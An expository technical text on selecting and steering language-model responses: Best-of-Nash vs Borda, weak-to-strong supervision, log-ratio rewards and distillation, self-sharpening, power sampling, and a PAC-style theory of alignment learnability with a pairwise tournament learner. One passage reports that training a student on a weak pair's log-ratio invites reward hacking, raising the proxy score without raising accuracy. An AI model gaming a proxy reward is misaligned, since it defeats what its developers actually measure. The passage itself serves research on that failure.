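All three rules do much better than a single draw. But Best-of-Nash beats Borda by only one to three points, and with 100 prompts a win rate has a standard error of up to five points. In another test, Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same base model on the same data. With N = 128, best-of-N won 64% of comparisons and Best-of-Nash won 68%. That difference would also be hard to distinguish from noise on 100 prompts.

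Cycles at the top of the ranking seem to be uncommon in this data. In 73.8% of the 64-response samples, the Borda winner beat every other response head to head. The equilibrium puts all its weight on such a response, so Best-of-Nash and Borda return the same answer. At most about a quarter of the samples had a cycle at the top. Those cycles were in the preference model's estimates, so some may come from the model's errors instead of real disagreement among people.

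## Can the guiding signal come from a weaker model or from the model itself?

Most methods for selecting or steering responses need a separate reward model, preference model or verifier. A developer without one can get a score from a small model already tuned for the desired behaviour, or from the reference policy itself, which assigns a probability to every response it generates.

### Two meanings of "weak-to-strong"

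"Weak-to-strong" originally meant that a weak supervisor guides a more capable model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a large model on labels from a small one and measured how much of the gap it closed between the small model's score and the score the large model reaches with correct labels. If the small model scores 60, and the large model scores 70 with the small model's labels and 80 with correct labels, the large model has recovered half the gap.

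A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. An extra training term that favours confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The student recovered much less of the gap on reward modelling for ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned most of what the task requires in pretraining. They also warn that this may not carry over to superhuman models, which will probably imitate human errors easily and won't have superhuman answers in their pretraining text.

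The weak model's errors still limit the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error in classification and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. Training for too long further reduces the gain because the strong model starts to fit the weak model's mistakes.

The phrase can also describe turning an unreliable model into a reliable system. In the theory of Hanneke and colleagues, the reference policy that writes the answers is weak, meaning it is right only some of the time, but the labels are correct. The experiments with GPT-4 instead trained a strong model on weak labels.

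### How two models define a reward

Suppose a developer tunes a small model π₀ to maximise a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. If training reaches the optimum, the tuned model π₁ is the tilted distribution, π₁ = π₀·exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio ranks the responses in the same order as r. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, β times the log-ratio is −0.17 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.63 for C. Adding β·log Z = 0.37 recovers the rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to build direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a reward model.

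Although training rarely reaches the optimum, any tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward that its log-ratio defines, as long as π₀ and π₁ can produce the same responses. The ratio therefore captures everything that tuning changed, including side effects such as shorter answers.

The ratio can also score unfinished text. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and by the next-token rule for the tilted distribution, each token v adds (V(sv) − V(s))/β to the log-ratio, where V is the soft value. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the log-ratio of a prefix s is (V(s) − V(x))/β, where V(x) is the soft value before any text is generated. A pair of existing models can therefore replace a separately trained value function. However, these soft values are for completions by the small model π₀, and a larger model might easily finish a solution that the small one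 would get wrong.

### Searching with a small pair

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the log-ratio of a small pair to guide a large model whose weights stay fixed.

1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. For each, have the large model write K continuations of L tokens.
3. Score all W·K partial responses by the small pair's log-ratio and keep the best W.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then return the one with the highest log-ratio.

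With W = 1, K = N and no limit on L, the method is best-of-N with the log-ratio as the score. It needs only samples from the large model, so it works through an API. The models can use different vocabularies, because the program can convert text between them. An earlier method, emulated fine-tuning, adds the small pair's log-ratio to the large model's log-probability for each next token, so it requires a shared vocabulary and access to those probabilities.

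In one set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on artificial preferences from a reward model that also graded the results. They then used the versions of GPT-2 from before and after this tuning to guide models of up to 8 billion parameters. On summarisation, the search beat the other inference-time methods by a wide margin and nearly matched tuning the large models directly. For positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search when β was well chosen, probably because changing the tone of a review mostly means changing single words.

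A harder test, run on models that are now old, used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0 and existing 7-billion-parameter models as guides. The tuned guide, Zephyr, beat GPT-4 Turbo only about 10% of the time after a correction for length. Guidance from Zephyr and its untuned version still raised the win rates of stronger models modestly, from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Two other methods, best-of-N with the same score and emulated fine-tuning, mostly gave results between those of the weak and the strong model.

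A weak model can guide a strong one here because it only has to rank text that the strong model has written. The search therefore can't produce anything better than the large model can write, and errors in the small pair's ranking determine how close it gets to that limit. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method helps on tasks with correct answers. Later work tested the log-ratio on such tasks, but used it to train the larger model.

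### Training a larger model on the ratio

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the strong model so that its own log-ratio, before and after training, matches the weak pair's. For each response in a dataset, the loss is

(1/|y|) · (γ·log[π_strong(y|x)/π_strong,0(y|x)] − log[π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)])²,

where |y| is the response's length and π_strong,0 is the strong model before training. The target is π_strong,0 multiplied by the weak pair's ratio to the power 1/γ. A γ below 1 therefore exaggerates the change that tuning made in the weak model.

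On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, DPO raised the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 2.4 to 4.0. Transferring that change to the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 39.7 to 49.6, while applying DPO to it directly gave 39.3. Its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. Transferring the change from a half-billion-parameter model raised the larger model's score to 45.0, even though DPO had not improved the smaller model's own score. Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the effect grows in the transfer. Because small models score near zero on Arena-Hard, the benchmark may fail to measure much of what they learned.

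In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train the student on its own responses, using the log-ratio at each token as the reward. Reinforcement learning on maths had raised their 1.5-billion-parameter weak model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7%. Training it to imitate the weak model lowered its accuracy to about 50%, but training it on the log-ratio instead raised it to 63.1%.

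The log-ratio is also open to reward hacking because it is an imperfect reward. Feng and colleagues found that a higher average log-ratio did not reliably mean higher accuracy. They attribute this to text that neither weak model is likely to write, where the ratio can be large but means little. In one comparison, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the direction of the ratio than training on responses of up to 2,000, but accuracy was lower (45.6% vs. 48.8%).

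The contrasting pair can also be two untuned models of different sizes. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the difference between two small models' next-token scores to those of the student's starting model, and trains the student to match the result. With untuned Qwen3 models of 4 and 0.6 billion parameters as the pair, the 8-billion-parameter student's average on four maths competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although both small models were worse at maths than the student. On code, its average rose only from 57.6% to 58.8%.

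#### On-policy reverse distillation

All these methods use the weak pair's ratio as the training target, so the student can learn only what the ratio contains. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the student on a verifier's reward and uses the ratio only to speed up learning.

1. The student writes responses and the verifier scores them. For each token, reinforcement learning gives a gradient g, which lists how much to raise or lower the score of every possible next token.
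2. At the same point in the text, compute the weak pair's log-ratio for every possible next token, subtract the average, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction d.
3. Replace g by g + λ·(d·g)·d, with λ normally 0.5.

If d = (1, 0), a gradient of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), and (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1). The method also strengthens updates that go against the weak model's training, as long as the verifier's reward supports them. It phases in this part gradually because the student's early responses are unreliable. If g is zero, the new gradient is also zero, so the weak model never produces an update by itself. This guarantee holds for the next-token scores at a single point in the text, but it doesn't strictly extend to the network's weights, which many points share.

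The table gives average scores. The student was about twice the size of the teacher. The last three columns average the scores from five checkpoints taken during training, so they reflect how fast the student learned as well as how well it did at the end.

| Task | Student before training | Weak teacher | Verifier only | Imitating the teacher | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
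| Logic and number puzzles | 5.0 | 44.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
| Code | 27.7 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use | 54.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

"Weak" here means small, since in all four cases the teacher had already been trained on the task and started well ahead of the student. Park and colleagues also report a higher average on three tasks (60.8) than the methods of Feng (37.8) and Yu (49.2). But those two methods don't use the verifier's reward, and training on that reward alone reached 45.4.

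The teacher's accuracy did not limit the student's. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, a teacher that was right 29% of the time helped a student reach about 88%. The method depends more on whether the student can earn some reward. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote mostly invalid answers, g was usually zero, so the method had nothing to amplify. The student's accuracy stayed below 20% with this method, compared with 40.5% with plain imitation.

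Side effects of the teacher's training can also carry over to the student. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the teacher had learned to write much shorter responses, and the student copied this and stalled at 52.5%. Replacing π₀ with a checkpoint from later in the teacher's training, when its responses were already short, removed most of this effect from the ratio, and the student reached 89.5%.

### The model's own likelihood as a reward

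A model can also guide itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a paper that came before their work on inference-time pessimism, use the log-probability of a whole response as its reward:

r(x, y) = log π_ref(y|x).

*Sharpening* is any process that moves a model towards responses to which it assigns a higher reward. It adds no new information, since the reference policy produces both the responses and their scores. Sharpening can still help because finding a model's most likely response is much harder than computing the probability of a given one. In the worst case the search is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most likely response only if that response has a probability above one half.

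Best-of-N with this reward returns the most likely of N samples, so it finds the most likely response overall only if that response is among them. Huang and colleagues prove a related limit for training. In the worst case, any method that learns from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the most likely response. This average is the coverage coefficient of a policy that always gives the most likely response. Accepting nearly optimal responses weakens the requirement considerably.

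Sharpening improves quality only if good responses tend to be more likely than bad ones. In the three-response example, response A has the highest probability (0.70) but the lowest reward, so best-of-N by likelihood converges to A, and expected reward falls from 0.315 to 0.2.

The main experiment selected the most likely of N = 50 samples and tested seven models on six tasks. The tasks were two sets of maths problems, a set of true-or-false logic questions, and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The models included several from the Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Sharpening beat a single random sample in all 42 combinations. It often, but not always, beat greedy decoding, which is a harder comparison. Every model improved on at least one task, and every task improved for at least one model. The gains usually levelled off after 10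 or 20 samples.

Accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. One cause was that the probabilities of weak models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, were a poor guide to correctness. The other was a bias towards short responses. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response, so the most likely response may skip the reasoning that leads to the right answer, as happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Dividing the log-probability by the length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger improvements.

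Huang and colleagues also found that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer. For the maths problems, this suggests that a better score could achieve much more. The result is less informative for questions with four options, because 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

### Sampling from powers of the distribution

When the reward is log π_ref, tilting multiplies π_ref by exp(log π_ref/β), which gives π_ref^(1 + 1/β). Tilting a model by its own likelihood therefore raises its distribution to the power α = 1 + 1/β. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws from this power distribution without a reward model, training data or a verifier.

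Lowering the temperature, a standard setting for text generation, also raises probabilities to a power, but does so one token at a time. Suppose a response begins with token a with probability 0.4 and then always continues the same way. Otherwise it begins with b and has three equally likely continuations, so each of those responses has probability 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution gives a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 to a and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 to b, so a begins 57% of responses. Low-temperature sampling squares the token probabilities, which gives a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 to a and 0.6² = 0.36 to b, so a begins only 31% of responses. The power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few likely responses over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a single plausible but wrong step can ruin a solution.

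The method samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard choice for distributions whose normalising sum is unknown. The program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything after it. If the rewriting uses π_ref itself, the program accepts the new version with probability min(1, (p_new/p_old)^(α−1)), where p_new and p_old are the reference probabilities of the two texts. At α = 4, it accepts a version half as likely as the old one an eighth of the time. After several attempts, it adds the next block.

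On three models of up to 7 billion parameters, this method nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500. It sometimes did better on programming problems and general requests, which the GRPO models had not been trained on. Its samples were also more varied than GRPO's.

The rewriting makes the method slow, but three papers speed it up. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids repeated rewriting and cuts the delay by a factor of more than 10. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, runs up to 17.6 times as fast, and is at least as accurate as Metropolis–Hastings. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting on points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. They report speed-ups of up to 12.6 times and the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

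*Scalable Power Sampling* treats Karan and Du's results as strong support for the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes reasoning already present in the base model more likely. Karan and Du also cite studies in which base models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than their trained versions. Their results show that much of the gain on these benchmarks was available without training, but similar average scores don't show that the two approaches solve the same problems. GRPO on small models may also be a poor guide to what longer training of larger ones can add. Power sampling is limited too, because sharpening makes a wrong answer more dominant if the model prefers it to every correct one.

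## When can a good selector be learned from a weaker reference's labelled samples?

The guarantees for best-of-N, inference-time pessimism and the top-1/M rule all assume a reward model and bound the loss in terms of that model's error. In August 2026, Hanneke and colleagues instead asked which reward classes allow a learner to build a reliable selector from labelled responses alone.

### PAC learning and the VC dimension

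Their definition follows *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), a model Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). In its basic form, an unknown rule labels each example yes or no. The learner knows a class of rules that contains the right one. It sees m random labelled examples and must output a rule with error at most ε on new examples from the same distribution. Because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner, the learner is allowed to fail with probability up to δ. The class is learnable if some m, depending only on ε and δ, is enough for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples.

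For example, suppose a weight counts as "medium" if it lies in some unknown interval. The learner can return the shortest interval that contains all the examples labelled "medium". That interval lies inside the true one, so mistakes happen only near the true interval's two ends. The error exceeds ε only if one of two end pieces, each with probability ε/2, contains no example, and the chance of that is at most 2(1 − ε/2)^m for m examples. So 148 examples are enough to keep the error to at most 0.05 with probability at least 0.95, however the weights are distributed.

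Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give a version of this argument for rectangles and then settle the general case. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible combination. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. If a class allows any finite number of separate intervals, its VC dimension is infinite.

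Blumer and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is finite, any method that returns a rule from the class that fits all the examples works, given enough examples. If it is infinite, then for every m there are 2m points that the class can label in every combination. With m examples, the learner sees at most half of those labels and can only guess the rest, so its average error is at least a quarter.

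### From labelled slates to a selector

In the alignment version, the unknown rule is the true reward r*, which scores each response 1 (good) or 0 (bad) and belongs to a known reward class. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw m prompts from an unknown distribution, and draw k responses to each from the reference policy. The k responses to one prompt form a *slate*.
2. Label every response with r*.
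3. Use the m labelled slates to build a selector.
4. For each new prompt, draw k fresh responses without labels, and let the selector pick one.

With m = 1,000 and k = 20, someone has to label 20,000 responses. The learner can draw samples from π_ref but doesn't see their probabilities, so the procedure could run through an API.

Error-free yes-or-no labels are realistic for proofs and software, but much less so for open-ended conversation. A developer with an automatic checker may also be able to run it on new prompts, and then needs no learned selector. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies that case. Its algorithm ranks responses by a score that takes little compute, then runs the verifier on one response after another until one passes. The set-up of Hanneke and colleagues fits cases where labels exist only for the training prompts, for instance because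 experts graded the responses by hand.

### The γ-coverage condition

No selector can pick a good response from a slate that has none. Hanneke and colleagues therefore assume that on almost every prompt the reference policy gives a good response with probability at least γ:

π_ref(r*(x, y) = 1 | x) ≥ γ.

The *γ-coverage condition* requires the reference policy to produce a good response with probability at least γ on each prompt. If k responses are sampled independently, the probability that all of them are bad is then at most (1 − γ)^k ≤ e^(−γk), which is at most ε once k reaches (1/γ)·log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that takes 93 responses if γ = 0.05 and about 4,600 if γ = 0.001. The reference policy can therefore be wrong most of the time and still satisfy the condition.

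The condition also implies that the coverage coefficient from the earlier theory is at most 1/γ when π* is the reference policy restricted to its good responses.

An average success rate is no substitute for γ. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 512 GSM8K questions from a small language model. A single response was right 20.9% of the time. If that had been the chance on every question, more than 99.9% of the questions would have had at least one right response among the 32. Only 77.2% did, so no selector could have scored higher than that on those samples. The gap arose because the model was almost never right on a large group of questions. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning remains necessary for such cases.

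The slate size is the same for all prompts, so it must be large enough for those with the lowest coverage, which can take a lot of compute. Dughmi and colleagues found that the combination of samples and verifier calls that needed the least compute varied widely between problems. On maths competition problems that the model could solve at all, their adaptive method always ended with a correct answer, while the best fixed combination with the same average compute succeeded in 74.4% of trials.

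### What "learnable" means for a selector

Hanneke and colleagues call a reward class *alignment learnable* if there is a single learning algorithm for which the following holds.

- For every γ, ε and δ there is a minimum slate size k₀.
- For every k ≥ k₀ there is a minimum number of training prompts m₀, which depends on k, ε and δ.
- For every reward function in the class, every distribution of prompts, every reference policy that satisfies the γ-coverage condition, and every m ≥ m₀, the selector picks a good response with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data.

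Each number in the list can depend only on what comes before it. A developer can work out k from γ, ε and δ, and then m from k, ε and δ, without knowing which prompts users will send or what the true reward function is. The slate size k comes first because training and test slates are the same size, and the amount of training data m may have to grow with k.

If the sample size m could instead depend on the distribution of prompts and the reference policy, every reward class would be learnable by memorising labels. There are only countably many texts, so for any fixed distribution a large enough training set contains nearly every prompt and response that is likely to come up. But nobody could say in advance how large that set must be. Requiring one m for all distributions rules out relying on memorisation, so the learner has to generalise to prompts it has never seen.

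The error ε covers both the case where the slate has no good response and the case where the selector picks a bad response from a slate that has a good one. More draws reduce the first risk, but only the training labels or prior knowledge of the reward class can reduce the second.

### The alignment dimension

A selector only has to avoid picking a bad response when a good one is also available. If both are good, it can pick either without identifying them as good. The *alignment dimension* therefore counts pairs of responses instead of single responses.

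A reward class *shatters* a set of d pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt, if for every choice of one winner per pair, some reward function in the class makes every winner good and every loser bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs, or infinite if there is no largest d.

For example, suppose A and B are the possible answers to one prompt, and C and D the possible answers to another. A class might contain these four reward functions.

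| Reward function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | good | bad | good | bad |
| r₂ | good | bad | bad | good |
| r₃ | bad | good | good | bad |
| r₄ | bad | good | bad | good |

Every combination of winners appears, so the class shatters the two pairs. Its alignment dimension is 2, because shattering three pairs would require eight functions. A training set that covers only the first prompt gives the learner no information about the second.

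If we replace r₄ with a function that makes all four answers good, the alignment dimension drops to 1, because there is no longer a function that makes B and D good and A and C bad. The VC dimension is still 2, since the four functions label B and D in all four combinations (both bad, only D good, only B good, both good).

The alignment dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. If a class shatters d pairs, it can label the second members of those pairs in every combination, so it also shatters d points in the VC sense. The pairs may share a prompt, but then they can't share a response, because that response would have to be good and bad at once.

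Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed on the reward class, in the sense defined above, if and only if this dimension is finite. To show that a finite dimension is enough, they build a learner that compares responses in pairs. Learning fails when the dimension is infinite for much the same reason it fails when the VC dimension is infinite. However much data the learner has, it has to guess the winners of far more pairs.

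Shattering d pairs takes 2^d different reward functions, so every finite class has a finite dimension. A class of a million functions, for example, has a dimension of at most 19. The same argument applies to any fixed neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16 billion) reward functions, so its dimension is at most 16 billion. It is therefore learnable under the theorem, provided that the true reward is one of those functions. In practice, however, the size of the dimension matters, and a bound of 16 billion is far too large to be useful to a developer.

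### An answer that is always good

Hanneke and colleagues use three small examples to show why more familiar approaches can't replace their theorem. The simplest has infinitely many prompts, each with the same two possible answers. The safe answer is good for every prompt, while the risky answer is good for some prompts and bad for others, in any pattern.

The VC dimension is infinite, because the class can label the risky answers to any number of prompts in every combination. But the alignment dimension is 0, because no reward function makes the safe answer bad, so the class doesn't shatter even one pair.

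Selection needs no training data. If the safe answer is in the slate, the selector returns it. If it isn't, every response in the slate is the risky answer. The γ-coverage condition makes it very likely that the slate contains a good response, so the risky answer is very probably good for this prompt.

The obvious alternative is to fit a reward function to the labels and run best-of-N with it. Suppose the risky answer is always bad, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. One function that fits the training labels perfectly marks the risky answer bad on every training prompt and good on every other prompt. On an unseen prompt, both answers then score 1. If best-of-N breaks the tie at random, it picks the bad answer about half the time, and under the worst-case tie-breaking that Hanneke and colleagues assume, it always does. More training data doesn't help if nearly every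 test prompt is still unseen. Other functions that fit the same labels would choose correctly, so the example doesn't rule out every way of fitting a reward, but it shows that the classical guarantee, under which any function that fits the labels is good enough, fails for selection.

Predicting exactly which responses in the slate are good is no better. That treats each possible set of good responses as a label, and the DS dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for problems with many labels, is also infinite in this example. A learner would have to find out whether the risky answer is good on each prompt, even though that makes no difference to the choice.

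The same gap appears when the learner writes its own answer instead of selecting one. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) describe a class in which the correct answers to each question are either 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. A learner can't infer which pair is correct for questions outside the training data, but answering 1 is always right.

### Answers in a fixed order of safety

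In a harder example, every method that chooses a yes-or-no reward function before the slate is given fails, even if that function can lie outside the class. So the trouble with fitting a reward is not only that the learner may pick the wrong function among those that fit.

Suppose the possible responses have a fixed order, and for each prompt, only those up to some cut-off are good. For example, each prompt could be a road and each response a driving speed from 1 to 101 mph, where only speeds up to the road's unknown limit are good. Every speed below a good one is also good, so the alignment dimension is 0 and the right selector returns the lowest speed in the slate.

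Suppose now that each road's limit is a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the reference policy proposes either the limit or 1 mph more, with equal probability. For a road that isn't in the training data, a yes-or-no reward has to mark each of the 101 speeds as good or bad without any information about the limit. When the slate contains, say, 61 and 62, there are three possibilities.

- The reward marks 61 good and 62 bad, and the selector is right.
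- It gives both the same mark, and a random tie-break is right half the time.
- It marks 61 bad and 62 good, and the selector is wrong.

As speed increases, the marks can switch from good to bad at most once more than from bad to good. Across the 100 possible limits, the sure successes therefore outnumber the sure failures by at most one, so the selector is right at most 50.5% of the time, hardly better than a single draw from the reference policy. Breaking ties in favour of the lower speed would fix the problem, but the learned reward would then contribute nothing to the choice.

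Hanneke and colleagues show that a form of pessimism succeeds on this example. The rule keeps every reward function that fits the training labels and accepts at least one response in the current slate, then picks a response that all of these functions accept. With 61 and 62 in the slate, at least one of them must be acceptable, so the limit is at least 61. Every remaining function accepts 61 and some reject 62, so the rule picks 61, using information from the slate that a reward fixed in advance lacks. This form of pessimism differs from limiting how far selection trusts a given reward model, because no reward model is given here.

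### One exceptional prompt

Pessimism can also leave the selector with no answer to choose. This can happen when the safe and risky answers from the earlier example swap roles on a single unknown prompt, where the risky answer is certainly good and the safe one may be bad.

Suppose the slate for a new prompt contains both answers, and we can't yet tell from the training data which prompt is the exception. Under some of the remaining reward functions the new prompt is ordinary and the risky answer is bad, while under others it is the exception and the safe answer is bad. Neither answer is acceptable under all of them, so the pessimistic rule can't pick either.

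Yet the class is easy to learn. Its alignment dimension is 1, because either answer can be the only good one on a given prompt, but the safe answer can't be bad on two prompts at once. A simple rule returns the safe answer whenever it is in the slate, unless the training labels have shown it to be bad on that prompt. Let q be the probability that a random slate belongs to the exceptional prompt and contains the safe answer. Apart from the small chance that the slate contains no good answer, the rule fails only if such a slate comes up now and none came up in training, which has probability q(1 − q)^m. For m = 100 this is below 0.4% for every q. Pessimism fails because it returns only answers that are certain to be good, although an answer that is bad on just one of infinitely many prompts would be enough.

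### Scores with more than two levels

The speed example rules out yes-or-no rewards, but most reward models return a real number. If each speed is scored by its negative, best-of-N always returns the lowest speed in the slate, which is correct whenever the slate contains an acceptable speed. A learner can choose this score before seeing any slate, so it needs no training data.

Real-valued scores also work in the other two examples. The safe answer gets a score of 1 and the risky one 0.5, and in the example with the exceptional prompt, the learner lowers the safe answer's score to 0 wherever training has shown it to be bad. So none of the three examples is evidence against the usual practice of training a reward model on comparisons and then running best-of-N. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a real-valued reward first and then optimising it would work for every class with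 a finite alignment dimension.

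## How does the learner that compares answers in pairs work?

Hanneke and colleagues use a learner that compares responses in pairs to prove that a finite alignment dimension is enough. It learns to tell which of two responses to a prompt is the good one, rather than rating each response on its own. For each new prompt, it runs a tournament among the k responses in the slate.

### The algorithm

Training uses the m labelled slates.

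1. Pick two of the k responses in each slate at random.
2. If exactly one of them is good, keep the pair and record which one. If both are good or both are bad, discard the pair.
3. From the remaining pairs, learn a judge, which takes a prompt and two responses and names one of the two as the winner.

For a new prompt, the program draws k responses and applies the judge to every pair, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. A response earns a point for each comparison it wins, and the program returns the response with the most points, breaking ties at random.

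The judge bases its decision on both candidates, whereas a yes-or-no reward is fixed in advance. In the example with roads and driving speeds, the judge only has to pick the lower of two speeds, so it doesn't need to estimate the road's limit.

### Why the winner is good

A pair is *mixed* if exactly one of its responses is good. If a slate has at least one good response and the judge is right about every mixed pair, the response with the most wins is good. With B bad responses in the slate, each good response has at least B wins because it beats all the bad ones, while each bad response has at most B − 1 because it can beat only the other bad ones. For example, with two good responses and three bad ones, each good one wins at least three comparisons and each bad one at most two. The judge's verdicts on pairs that aren't mixed can be arbitrary, and can even form a cycle.

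A knockout would also work under this assumption, with only k − 1 comparisons. The program would keep one response as champion and compare it with each of the others in turn. Once a good response became champion, no bad one could replace it.

The full tournament tolerates errors better, though. If a slate has at least three good responses, a single misjudged pair can't make a bad response win. With B bad responses in the slate, a bad one would have at most B wins, while the good ones would average more than B because they also earn wins against each other.

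### Partial concept classes

Every reward function gives a yes-or-no answer for each mixed pair and is undefined on the other pairs. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) developed the theory of such functions, which are defined at only some points. The learner sees only examples on which the true function is defined.

The VC dimension extends to partial classes, as long as the functions that produce the combinations of labels are defined at every point. When the points are pairs of responses and the labels are winners, this VC dimension is the alignment dimension. Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, so the judge is learnable whenever the alignment dimension is finite.

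The usual method, returning any function that fits the training data, can fail here. Suppose there are 1,000 points, and each function in the class outputs "yes" on 500 of them and is undefined on the rest. Answering "yes" everywhere is always right. But a learner that must return a function from the class has to guess which 500 points will come up, and its function is undefined wherever it guesses wrong.

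Filling in the undefined values doesn't always help either. Alon and colleagues construct a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which every way of filling them in produces a class of infinite VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues therefore need a learner that doesn't commit to a single function.

### The one-inclusion graph

In the late 1980s, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced a suitable method for ordinary yes-or-no functions. Suppose the learner has n mixed pairs with known winners and one new pair to judge, and all n + 1 pairs are different.

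1. List every combination of n + 1 winners that some reward function in the class allows. Each combination is a node of the graph.
2. Draw an edge between two nodes if they disagree on exactly one pair.
3. Give each edge a direction so that no node has more than d outgoing edges, where d is the VC dimension. This is always possible, because no part of the graph has more than d edges per node.
4. Find the nodes that agree with the n known winners. If there is only one, use its verdict on the new pair. If there are two, they disagree only on the new pair, so an edge joins them, and the learner chooses the node that the edge points to.

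The learner sets the edge directions without using the known winners. If we hide each of the n + 1 winners in turn, the learner gets a hidden winner wrong only if the edge for that pair points away from the true node. At most d edges do, so the learner makes at most d mistakes. The new pair comes from the same distribution as the others and is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance of a mistake on it is at most d/(n + 1).

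The class with one exceptional prompt shows what the directions do. There are n + 1 different prompts, each with a mixed pair of the safe answer and the risky one. Either the safe answer wins every pair, or the risky answer wins exactly one. The graph is a star with "safe wins everywhere" at the centre.

If every edge points to the centre, each outer node has one outgoing edge and the centre has none. The judge then picks the safe answer on every new prompt, which is the simple rule that solved this example before. If every edge points outwards, the centre has n + 1 outgoing edges, and the judge picks the risky answer on every new prompt, even though the safe answer won every comparison in its training data. Both judges fit the training data equally well, so the edge directions are a careful way to break ties.

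The bound d/(n + 1) is an average over training sets, but PAC learning requires a small error with probability at least 1 − δ. Alon and colleagues achieve this by taking a majority vote of many one-inclusion judges, each based on about 3d training pairs. The error is then at most a constant times (d·log² n + log(1/δ))/n. Hanneke and colleagues use this version.

The squared logarithm is avoidable. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, combine judges trained on longer and longer parts of the data and prove an error of at most

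9.64 · (d + log(2/δ))/n,

which is the best possible rate up to the constant.

Discarding pairs doesn't weaken the result. If a share μ of all pairs is mixed, the learner keeps about μ·m of its m pairs, so its error on mixed pairs is about d/(μ·m). The same share of test pairs is mixed, so the chance that a random test pair is mixed and misjudged is about d/m, whatever μ is.

### The error budget

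The selector can fail only if the slate contains no good response or the judge gets a mixed pair wrong. Hanneke and colleagues allow a probability of ε/2 for each.

If γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, at least one response in five is good and the selector may fail on 5% of prompts. The slate size must be at least (1/γ)·log(2/ε) = 5·log 40 ≈ 18.4, so k = 19. The probability that a slate of 19 contains no good response is at most 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 1.4%, within the allowed 2.5%.

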